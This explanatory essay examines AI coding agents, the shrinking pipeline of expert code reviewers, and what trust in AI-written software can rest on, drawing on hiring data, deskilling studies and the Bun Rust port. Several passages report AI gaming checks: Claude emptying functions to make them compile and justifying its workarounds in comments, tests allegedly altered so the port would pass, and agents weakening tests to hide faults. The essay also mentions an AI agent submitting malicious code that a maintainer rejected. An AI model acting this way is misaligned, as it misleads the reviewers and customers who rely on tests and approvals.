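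These are good reasons not to blame AI for the whole weak job market, but unemployment is a poor measure of the supply of reviewers. A computer science graduate who sells phones counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that put unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026 and underemployment at 42%, which means that about two in five work in jobs that don't normally need a degree. Many of them might have become programmers, accountants or something else, and the unemployment rate doesn't show which.

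### Hiring in software

Employment figures suggest that fewer programmers are entering the field, though each figure has a weakness. Drawing on an earlier edition of the payroll study, *The Capability Transfer* reports that employment of American developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025. That peak came at the end of a technology hiring boom, so the fall looks larger than it would if measured from an ordinary year.

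*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) covers nearly all online job advertisements in the United States and reports that, after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for junior developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior developers. That could partly reflect stronger demand for seniors, and advertisements don't measure hiring directly. *Developer jobs under AI pressure?*, from the German technology site heise online, reports that the number of advertised junior positions has halved, but raises the question of whether AI or a poor economy is responsible.

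Some indicators are more positive. *The Capability Transfer* reports that American employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from that year's class, after planning to hire 2.4% fewer the previous autumn. That survey covered graduates in general, not programmers specifically. The Economic Policy Institute finds no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries, but an industry can keep its total employment steady while replacing juniors with seniors.

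Future intake also depends on how many people study computer science. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* notes that graduates in the subject now have some of the highest unemployment rates of any major, alongside those in anthropology and art history. If that puts students off, the number of graduates will fall about four years later, even if employers want to hire again by then.

Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German companies in manufacturing and the information economy. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, significantly more for beginners than for experienced staff. The researchers had predicted that companies would want additional experienced staff to supervise the AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too. If the managers are right, companies won't be able to count on hiring experts from each other.

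### Entry-level jobs that teach less

A company could hire as many beginners as before and still end up with fewer reviewers if its beginners learned less. Hiring data would not show this, because a junior who approves an agent's work all day counts the same as one who spends the day debugging. In laboratory experiments, people learned less from a single session with AI, but in courses the average loss in learning was close to zero. Neither result shows what happens over several years in a job.

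In a survey experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine that their company had more work than its staff could do, and described the work either as standardised or as requiring judgement. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a new junior when the work required judgement. This suggests that beginners may lose the standardised work they have traditionally started with. If AI does that work, companies may still want juniors, but only those who can already do what people used to learn on the job.

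Westby and colleagues found a similar pattern in software. According to Rost and Stephany's summary of that study, employers wanted more experience and more problem-solving in the junior positions that remained. Such a job could teach new employees more than the old kind did, since they get hard problems sooner, but it's only available to people who have already learned the basics elsewhere.

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes a worse outcome among freelancers. Clients increasingly produce a first draft with AI, then pay a freelancer less to correct it than they used to pay for the writing. A writer who used to spend the day writing now spends it removing errors. The same thing happened earlier to translators, when agencies began paying them lower rates to correct machine translations. Rajpal argues that people learn less from correcting work than from producing it, and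 that AI will eventually do the correcting too, leaving freelancers without their old skill or a new one to replace it.

Rajpal's position paper is based partly on unfinished interviews, and Rajpal acknowledges that employed engineers have colleagues who review their code and employers who pay for training. The claim that correcting teaches little also needs its own evidence, since people may learn a good deal from finding out what they missed.

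### What employers can do about it

Giving experienced engineers time to teach is the obvious remedy, but it leaves them less time to review the agents' code, and many companies are already short of review time. Hiring plans tend to leave this out. In Lambert and Schindler's model of hiring, a junior's value to a company comes from the work the junior does now and from the chance of becoming a senior. Wages and the senior time spent on supervision reduce that value.

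A company may also lose the people it trains. Lambert and Schindler cite a field experiment in which hiring inexperienced workers revealed how good they were. This helped the workers find other jobs but did little for the employers who had first hired them. So even if every company would benefit from a larger supply of experts, each might prefer that the others train them.

Some evidence suggests that contact with experienced colleagues helps. Besides the study of feedback on code, Lambert and Schindler cite a study of a fully remote company whose new employees were more productive and less likely to leave after being trained in person. In another study, one office day a month raised productivity and increased communication with managers. None of these studies tested whether employees became better at finding faults in code, and no company appears to have published such a result for a scheme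 in which senior staff teach juniors to supervise AI.

The consultancy Accenture is trying to use coding agents to teach developers. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype called SHIELD that runs beside a coding agent. For each change, the agent records what it did, why, what alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD picks out ideas that the developer may not know and queues a question for them. If the answer shows a gap in the developer's knowledge, SHIELD writes a short lesson and later checks whether the developer has understood it.

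In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to fix a program that resends failed payment messages. The agent makes the program wait longer after each failure, with some randomness added, and SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the purpose of the change. If thousands of machines try again at the same moment, they can overload a service that has just recovered. A developer who merely accepted the fix might never have thought about that.

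So far, Mehra and colleagues report only "promising feedback" from demonstrations inside the company, and they have not yet run their planned tests with users. Developers choose when to answer the questions, so those with the longest review queues may never get to them. The lessons also depend on the agent's account of its reasons. If that account is mistaken, SHIELD could teach the mistake to the person who is supposed to catch it.

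### Experts who lose the skill

Nobody appears to have published a study that tested experienced programmers before and after a long period of working through agents, so the evidence from programming is engineers' own reports that their skills are fading. Other professions have used automation for longer, and two studies of them are often cited.

The more recent one is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system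 in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction:

| Examinations without AI | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant, and each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the drop, the doctors became noticeably worse at unaided detection within three months.

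But this was an observational study, and the doctors' circumstances also changed. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than without it a few months earlier. AI normally raises the detection rate, so something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, had probably lowered it. The same cause may explain some of the drop in the detection rate in unaided examinations.

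The doctors' task resembles code review in that both involve searching for something that may not be there. But the doctors still did every examination themselves, nearly half of them without AI, so an engineer who leaves all coding to an agent gives up far more practice than the doctors did. On the other hand, an engineer can return to a difficult piece of code the next morning, while a doctor has to notice the growth as the camera passes.

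*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with varying levels of automation and some unusual situations. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to the automation, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

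If programmers are like pilots, they may keep the ability to type a loop from memory for years, since it resembles hand-flying. But review also requires following a program's state in one's head and noticing when a reassuring message can't be right, and these skills are closer to what the pilots found difficult. The engineer who wrote in *The New Atlantis* reported the opposite pattern, losing the ability to write the code for a tree but still understanding it. One person's account is weaker evidence than results from 16 pilots, but it is about programming.

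Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they couldn't show that anyone had got worse. Some may never have been good at these tasks. The study also suggests that the loss isn't inevitable, because pilots who followed the flight actively while the automation was on seemed to keep their thinking skills better. Reviewers might stay in practice in the same way by working out what a change should do before reading the agent's version.

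Neither study followed people for long after they went back to working unaided, so neither shows whether a few weeks of practice would restore any skill they had lost. An expert who can recover that quickly is still part of the supply.

### A thousand experts

A simple calculation shows how slowly a smaller intake takes effect. Suppose an industry has 1,000 expert reviewers, training takes eight years, and each year 40 newly trained reviewers replace the 4% who leave. These numbers are invented, but 4% a year corresponds to a career of roughly 25 years as an expert.

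If the industry now cuts its intake of beginners by a quarter and keeps it there, the number of experts stays the same for eight years, because the people who become experts in those years had already started before the cut. In the ninth year only 30 arrive while 40 leave, and the total drops to 990. After another seven years about 930 remain. The decline gradually slows as the total approaches 750, where the 4% who leave each year equal the 30 who arrive.

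Skill loss would look quite different. Suppose the intake stays the same, but a further 2% of experts each year lose the skill for good, so that 6% leave:

| Years after the change | Intake cut by a quarter | 6% leave each year instead of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 870 |
| 16 | 930 | 790 |
| 24 | 880 | 742 |
| Eventually | 750 | 667 |

If AI is already damaging the supply of reviewers in 2026, the effect that could be visible now is skill loss among existing experts. Junior hiring began to fall in 2022, so if experts take eight years to train, the resulting shortage would begin in about 2030. Until then, good reviews don't show that a company is hiring enough juniors. If its reviews have got worse, the company should first check workload, attention and lack of practice, because reduced junior hiring can't be the cause yet.

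The early years might look like an improvement. Say each trainee takes up a tenth of an expert's time. With 40 beginners a year there are 320 trainees, who together take up the time of 32 experts. After eight years of the smaller intake there are 240, who take up the time of 24. The industry has gained the time of eight experts and saved 80 junior salaries without losing any reviewers.

Taking on more beginners after a shortage is noticed would not add experts for eight years. If the industry restored its old intake in year 16, with 930 experts left, the number would fall to about 880 by year 24, when the first of the additional beginners would finish training.

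Beginners who never learn enough to review reduce the supply of experts as much as beginners who are never hired. If the industry kept hiring 40 a year but a quarter of them never became good enough to review, the first column of the table would still apply, even though hiring figures would show no decline. If hiring also fell as in that column, only about 22 new experts would arrive each year, and about 880 experts would remain after 16 years.

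The calculation leaves out some ways the industry could adjust. People might enter the profession later, at 27 instead of 23. The payroll data can't yet rule this out, because most workers now in their late twenties looked for their first jobs before hiring had fallen far. Better training, perhaps with AI tutors, could also shorten the eight years. If training took four years, the fall to 930 would come after 12 years instead of 16, but a larger intake would also reverse it sooner.

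### If the need for reviewers changes

Whether 930 experts are too few depends on how much work there is for them. If AI reviewers and better tests took over three-tenths of what experts now do, the industry would need 700 experts. The reduced intake would always supply enough, because the number of experts never falls below 750, and continuing to train 40 a year would prepare people for jobs that wouldn't exist. If these tools took over only a tenth of the work, the industry would need 900 experts, and the shortage would begin about 21 years after the cut.

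The need for expert reviewers could also grow. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled in little more than a year. If the whole industry had to check twice as much code to the same standard and at the same speed, it would need 2,000 experts and immediately be short of 1,000, far more than the 70 lost to a smaller intake by year 16. Changes in the amount of code, and in how much of it people have to read, can outweigh any change in hiring, and they take effect within months.

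A company that decides in 2026 how many beginners to hire is partly forecasting what AI will be able to check in 2034. Nobody can make that forecast with much confidence, but training too few people is harder to correct than training too many. A company that trains too many can stop within a year, though it will have spent money on salaries and the people it trained may have to find other work. If it trains too few, it has to wait most of a decade for new experts or compete for existing ones with every other company that made the same mistake.

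## What trust in AI-written software can rest on

Customers of the online shop will never see the code behind its download button, and any who think about it assume that somebody competent checked it. An approval records that somebody looked at the code, but its value to customers depends on how many faults that person catches.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a company receives 1,000 proposed changes, 100 of them faulty, and every reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. (These rates are illustrative.) Every reviewer then approves 810 of the 900 sound changes, and the rest depends on the faults:

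| Faults the reviewer catches | Faulty changes approved | All changes approved | Faulty share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 840 | 3.6% |
| 20% | 80 | 890 | 9.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 10.0% |

The reviewer in the last row rejects sound and faulty changes equally often, as random rejection would, so an approved change is as likely to be faulty as an unreviewed one. The reviewer who catches 20% of faulty changes reduces that risk only slightly, despite rejecting 110 changes and presumably looking quite strict.

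The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before review, the odds that a change is faulty are 1 to 9. Approval multiplies those odds by the ratio of the share of faulty changes the reviewer approves to the share of sound changes the reviewer approves. For the first reviewer, this ratio is 0.3/0.9, or a third, so the odds fall to 1 to 27. For the second, it is 0.8/0.9, so the odds fall to about 1 to 10.

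The share of changes that are faulty when they reach review depends on the steps before it, such as testing. If better tests had cut the faulty changes from 100 to 20 in every 1,000, the first two reviewers would leave 0.7% and 1.8% of approved changes faulty. The gap between them would shrink from 5.4 percentage points to 1.1, so reviewer skill would matter much less. This assumes that reviewers catch the same share of the remaining faults as before, which is optimistic because tests probably remove the easy ones first.

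Percentages also don't show how many faulty changes get through. If the company merged three times as many changes, the better reviewer would let through 90 faulty ones, more than the weaker reviewer did before.

Customers can't see any of these rates. A weak reviewer's approval looks the same as a strong reviewer's, so approvals could lose most of their value without any visible change. Customers would then have to rely on something else, such as tests, proofs or someone accountable for the result.

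### Human approval and the Amazon outages

The clearest evidence on human approval would come from a serious failure where the company said that AI wrote the faulty change and explained who approved it. Amazon denies that its outages, which people often cite, are an example.

The dispute began when the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at AWS, the company's cloud division. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* describes a 13-hour outage in December 2025, which came after engineers let an agent called Kiro make changes. AWS published a rebuttal that GeekWire, a technology news site, calls unusually pointed. It said that the disruption had affected a single service and that the claim of a second outage was false. But according to The Stack, another technology site, the company also began to require more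 human approval by introducing "mandatory peer review for production access".

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts four severe incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week of March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document about the problems, and only the first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

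Amazon replied that there was no such rule, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Outsiders can't determine whether AI-assisted changes contributed to the outages. Amazon has the records, but it sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the answer. The first version of the document suggests that somebody at Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, but it doesn't establish that they contributed. The outages therefore can't serve as evidence that reviewers missed faults in AI-written code.

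Large systems also fail without AI-written code. Hall (2026) points out in *AI code quality* that the AWS disruption of October 2025 began with a race condition in an automated system for managing internet addresses, and that the published cause was not AI-written code. Blaming AI for an increase in outages requires knowing how many there were before AI-written code.

Amazon blames systems that let one team's mistake do more damage than it should have. If that is right, code review may have been the wrong remedy, since the bad advice reached the engineer before there was any change to review. Limiting how far a mistake can spread works no matter who made it, and doesn't require anyone to spot the mistake in advance.

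Human approval sometimes works as intended. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a maintainer had rejected an AI agent's malicious code.

Reviewers could catch more if they knew where to look. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a study with 17 practitioners and a follow-up survey of 43 software professionals. Reviewers usually know how senior a colleague is and which parts of the program they tend to rush, and can ask them about anything odd. In a language model's output, however, a guess looks as confident as a routine step. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, proposes that review tools mark the riskier parts of a change so that reviewers can focus on them.

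Some of those lost cues may have been misleading. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, engineers rated identical code differently depending on the author's job title. If a tool's risk marks were wrong, reviewers would skip passages they needed to read, so researchers would first have to test the marks against known faults.

Of the four bases of trust, human approval depends most directly on the expertise in the original claim. The reviewer has to follow the code, know the program around it and often know the field it serves. People have usually learned to follow code by writing it, but they can learn about a field such as fuel reserves or hospital billing without writing any.

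### A million lines under one engineer

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, is a much better documented case, in which trust rests mainly on tests. Its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had Claude translate the program's 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days.

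Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing because code used memory it had already released. The Rust compiler rejects most code that does this. By Sumner's estimate, a translation by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and the team would never have done it. With Claude the work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
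2. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. One instance of Claude wrote each new file, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections.
3. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, and as many as 64 instances worked through them at once.
4. Claude fixed failing tests until the whole test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

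The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days, so most of the 11 days went into making the translated code compile and pass its tests.

The test suite already existed. On Linux it contained about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. It was written in TypeScript, a different language from both the old program and the new one, so the same tests could run against both.

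The AI reviewers caught some serious faults. In one, the new code passed memory to a library, then released the memory before the library had used it. The code compiled and looked plausible. The reviewing instance saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and had been told to assume that the code was wrong.

Sumner also intervened by correcting the process that produced the code rather than the code itself. When Claude was making functions compile by emptying them out and writing long comments to justify its workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours.

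He merged the translation on 14 May 2026, adding just over a million lines. He had read a lot of it alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, but he doesn't claim to have read it all, which would have meant reading about 92,000 lines a day.

### What the tests missed

By July users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked before a change and fail after it. Anthropic gives the same number, and Sumner and Anthropic say the team has fixed them all. Both have a commercial reason to present the port as a success, but few companies publish their mistakes in this much detail.

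Several of the faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, the Zig version registered a file inside an `assert`, a statement that checks whether something is true. Claude used the similar Rust statement `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of the version that users install, so that version never registered the file. Everything still worked in the debug version, which keeps these statements. A reviewer who knew Rust well might have spotted this, and so might a tester who had never written Rust but tried the affected feature in the version for users.

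Another fault came from a placeholder. Claude had set a number to 64, much lower than in the original, and had noted in a comment that this was temporary. The placeholder reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Someone who knew little Rust could have caught the mistake by reading the comment and checking whether the number was still there, or by testing Bun on a very large project.

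Kelley (2026) makes the sharpest objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He asks why the Zig version had so many faults if the test suite was good enough to catch faults in a million lines that people hadn't fully reviewed. The question is a good one, though Kelley is hardly neutral, since he created Zig and writes scathingly about Bun's engineering and about Sumner as a manager.

Part of the answer is that the tests only had to check that the new program behaved like the old one, which is a narrower task than he implies. The Rust compiler ruled out many of the memory faults that the tests had missed. But neither check catches a fault that compiles and that no test covers. The `debug_assert!` mistake was one of these, and there could be others that nobody has found.

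Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics also complained that the team had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that the team skipped or deleted no tests, which could be true even if it altered some. Some alterations would have been reasonable. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory for this and read the file successfully, so the test failed because the program had improved. But an agent could also weaken a test to hide a fault, so somebody has to be able to tell whether an alteration is justified.

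*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release with the Rust code on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Claude Code had been using the new version since June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. The stable release also added 1,517 tests from the suite for Node.js, the older program that Bun is designed to replace. Node.js developers had already decided what those tests should expect, so the tests are less likely to repeat a misunderstanding on Bun's side.

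### Who decides what to test

Tests work unusually well for a port, because the new program should do what the old one did. The shop's download feature had no such reference to check against. Its test passed even though the code leaked customers' orders, because nobody had thought to test a request for someone else's order.

Asking an AI to write the tests doesn't remove the difficulty. Zietsman argues that an AI reviewer with no independent statement of what the code should do ends up checking the code against itself. Tests that the agent derives from its own code have the same problem. Zietsman instead wrote scenarios in nearly ordinary English, such as which items should appear on the second page of a list, and had a program run them. The scenarios caught every planted fault, including the medical coding mistake that all four AI tools had missed. That was almost inevitable because Zietsman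 knew where the faults were, whereas a company would have to write its scenarios without that knowledge.

Tests can be wrong as well as incomplete. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found faulty tests in coding benchmarks, which researchers use to compare AI models. A test can be too loose and accept bad code. It can also be too strict and reject good code, and an agent that keeps working until every test passes may then replace a correct solution with a wrong one.

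*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) gives examples of faults that automated checks tend to miss. In one, a user grants a permission for a single session and the code stores it as permanent. The code is valid and doesn't crash. Kwon also had a quality-assurance engineer, who wasn't an expert coder, list problems in five files before an AI reviewed them. In the original comparison, the AI fully identified at most two of the engineer's eight problems, and it missed three about incomplete or badly formatted documentation. The comparison favours the engineer, because the engineer's list defined what counted as a problem and the AI reported dozens of others. It still suggests that someone with little coding skill can add something to an AI review.

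Good testing therefore needs people who know what users will do, what the field requires and how software tends to fail. People can learn what users do and what the field requires without writing code. Knowing how software fails may come partly from writing it, but testers also learn this by breaking other people's programs. Random testing reduces the number of cases they have to imagine. Bun's team now uses a program to feed generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. By July it had done this 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes that people review.

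The port can't show that an engineer without coding experience could have supervised it. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, before AI could do much of the work, and had earlier translated another large program by hand. He drew on that experience when he decided to translate everything at once.

### What a proof guarantees

A test tries particular inputs, while formal verification covers all of them. It is a mathematical proof, which a computer checks, that code meets a specification. For the shop's download feature, the specification might begin like this:

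*For every request, each order in the returned spreadsheet belongs to the customer who is logged in.*

The original code fails because customer 18 can get customer 17's orders by asking for them. Suppose the agent changes it to ignore the number in the request and look up the logged-in customer's orders instead. The proof then takes two steps. The lookup returns only the orders of the customer it is given, and that customer is the one who is logged in. It follows that all customers, including those nobody thought to test, can get only their own orders.

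A small, well-tested program can check each step of such a proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. This makes proofs attractive for AI-written code, because if the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read the code to know that it meets the specification.

Somebody still has to read the specification. If a shop requires only that its order download never show a customer someone else's order, a function that always returned an empty spreadsheet would satisfy the requirement. The shop also has to require that all of the logged-in customer's orders appear. Even then, the specification doesn't cover whether the prices are right or how long the download takes.

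The proof also assumes that the lookup works as described and that the login system identifies people correctly. If an attacker can log in as customer 17, the download feature will give the attacker that customer's orders and still meet the specification.

CompCert, a C compiler, shows both the value and the limits of proof. Its developers proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Researchers at the University of Utah later tested compilers with large numbers of random programs, and in 2011 they reported faults in every compiler they tested, including CompCert. But they found no wrong translations in the steps that CompCert's proof covered, although such faults were common in the other compilers. A newer example is Djinnlang, the experimental language in which people write only specifications.

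Bun's move to Rust applied the same idea on a smaller scale. For ordinary Rust code, the compiler guarantees that the program never uses memory it has released, whatever the input. The guarantee is narrow, so it did nothing to prevent the 19 regressions. It is also incomplete, because about 4% of Bun's Rust code is marked `unsafe`, which lets programmers do things the compiler can't check. Bun still depends on tests and reviewers for that code.

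Formal verification moves the need for expertise from the code to the specification. The people who check the specification need some logic, a good knowledge of the program's field and the ability to imagine how a program could meet the specification and still be useless. Experience with ordinary coding might help, since someone who has built a login system will probably think of more ways for one to fail, but it is not the obvious way to learn to write specifications, and many programmers have never written one. Specialists also have to maintain the proof checkers, though a few can serve many companies, as the few people who still write assembly do.

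### Someone who answers for the code

Accountability can support trust in software, as it does with bridges. People who use a bridge rarely check the engineer's calculations, and rely partly on knowing that someone will be held responsible if it falls down. Accountability gives somebody a reason to look for faults and repair the damage, although it doesn't find faults by itself.

Two large open-source projects have written rules that require contributors to review AI-written code before maintainers do, which protects the maintainers' time. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, lets contributors use AI, but only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to submit a change. That person must review the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read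 and review AI-written code before they ask anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it.

LLVM also forbids using AI on issues labelled as good first tasks for newcomers. The project keeps these tasks as learning opportunities, even though an agent could often finish them faster. The rule is meant to protect the supply of future reviewers, and it does the project little harm because such issues are rarely urgent.

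Neither rule stops a contributor from signing for code they don't understand, and the maintainers may find out only when they ask a question or something breaks.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of products with digital components to assess security risks, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period and report those that attackers are exploiting. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and the Act doesn't require a person to read every line. A manufacturer could try to comply by combining AI reviewers, tests and proofs, but it would still be responsible if they failed.

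Amazon has adopted a similar principle for its own software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced a revised guideline under which the outcome matters most, not which tools they use. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility if engineers can judge the outcome before customers do, but otherwise it makes them answerable for faults they had no realistic chance of finding.

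Safety-critical industries rely on checks made before software is used, rather than on blame after it fails. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, someone other than the developer must do many of the checks. A tool can do some of this work only after its users have shown that it is dependable enough.

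Bun's separation of authors and reviewers resembles this arrangement, but two instances of the same model tend to miss the same faults. A company that wants independent checks would gain more from a different kind of check, such as a proof or a review by a specialist in the field, than from a third instance.

Accountability depends on people who can trace a failure to its cause, and on auditors, insurers or regulators who can tell a serious checking process from one in which people sign off without checking. Lawyers and auditors don't learn their jobs by writing code, but the investigators they rely on may have to read a lot of it under pressure. If nobody can do that, a court can still make the company pay, but customers may wait a long time for a fix.

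### Software no person reads

Some teams already work without reading the code. In early 2026, engineers at StrongDM, a security company, described a practice in which people are not allowed to write or review code. Instead, people write scenarios describing what a user should be able to do, and they hide these from the coding agents so that the agents can't tailor the code to them. The agents' software is then tested with imitations of services such as Slack, and an AI model judges how often it does what the scenarios describe.

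One objection to AI-written tests, that the agent writing the code controls them, doesn't apply to the hidden scenarios. But the scenarios don't help with situations that none of them describes. The account also comes from the company itself, and its methods would be more convincing if outsiders had counted the faults that reached customers.

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, makes a more moderate case. It argues that an agent can write 500 lines in five seconds, while a person needs about thirty minutes to review them properly, so reviewers end up quibbling over style or approving code without much thought. It proposes that people write down the limits within which agents may work and use tests and other automated checks to enforce them. Engineers would step in when a change broke one of those limits. They would also occasionally read parts of the agents' code together, to understand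 the system rather than to look for faults.

Nearly every company runs libraries that outsiders wrote and none of its employees has read. It trusts them because they have worked for years in thousands of other programs. If an unread AI-written program had a similar record, refusing to use it would be hard to justify. The comparison is weaker for a new program, which has no record. It is also weaker because someone usually understood a library's code when they wrote it, while unread AI-written code may never have been understood by anyone.

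Whether people can keep up also depends on how much a company is willing to spend. At Thoughtworks' rate of 500 lines in half an hour, reading the million lines that Bun's port added would take about 1,000 hours. Two engineers working full time could have done it in the 14 weeks between the merge and the stable release. They would have been bored and would probably have missed things, and the code was still changing during those weeks. But 1,000 hours is far less than the three engineer-years that Sumner thought a port by hand would take. Companies that save that much on writing could spend some of the savings on reading, at least for the parts where a fault would do the most harm.

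Bun's later history suggests what happens when agents' output keeps growing. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, about 67 more a day. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later found more than 5,000 open pull requests in total. In the previous month the bot had made about 15,800 commits (recorded changes) and Sumner 790. Piirainen quotes Sumner saying that most of the project's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

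Both writers are critical bloggers, and these figures don't show that the code was bad. A large queue could mean that people or automated checks were still holding back changes that weren't ready. The project reached a stable release and has kept fixing issues since. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists fixes for 166 issues on 10 October, though many of those were probably unrelated to the port. But a handful of maintainers couldn't read changes arriving at that rate, so the project has to depend heavily on its tests, compiler and AI reviewers.

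A team that stops reading its agents' code also needs a plan for faults the agents can't fix. Engineers who know the program can take over. If nobody knows it, someone has to learn a large system from scratch while customers wait, and Naur would have doubted that documents alone could teach it. Keeping programs small and splitting them into replaceable parts would make such faults easier to handle. A company could then discard a part that nobody understood and have an agent write another, provided it had a specification or good tests to judge the replacement by.

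Thoughtworks worries that without review comments, which have taught a generation of programmers, juniors may learn to instruct an AI but not to judge a design. It proposes that a senior engineer, a junior and an agent work together, with the senior explaining decisions as they come up. That could teach juniors a good deal about design and give them someone other than the code's author to question. But Thoughtworks offers no evidence yet that juniors who learn this way become good at finding faults.
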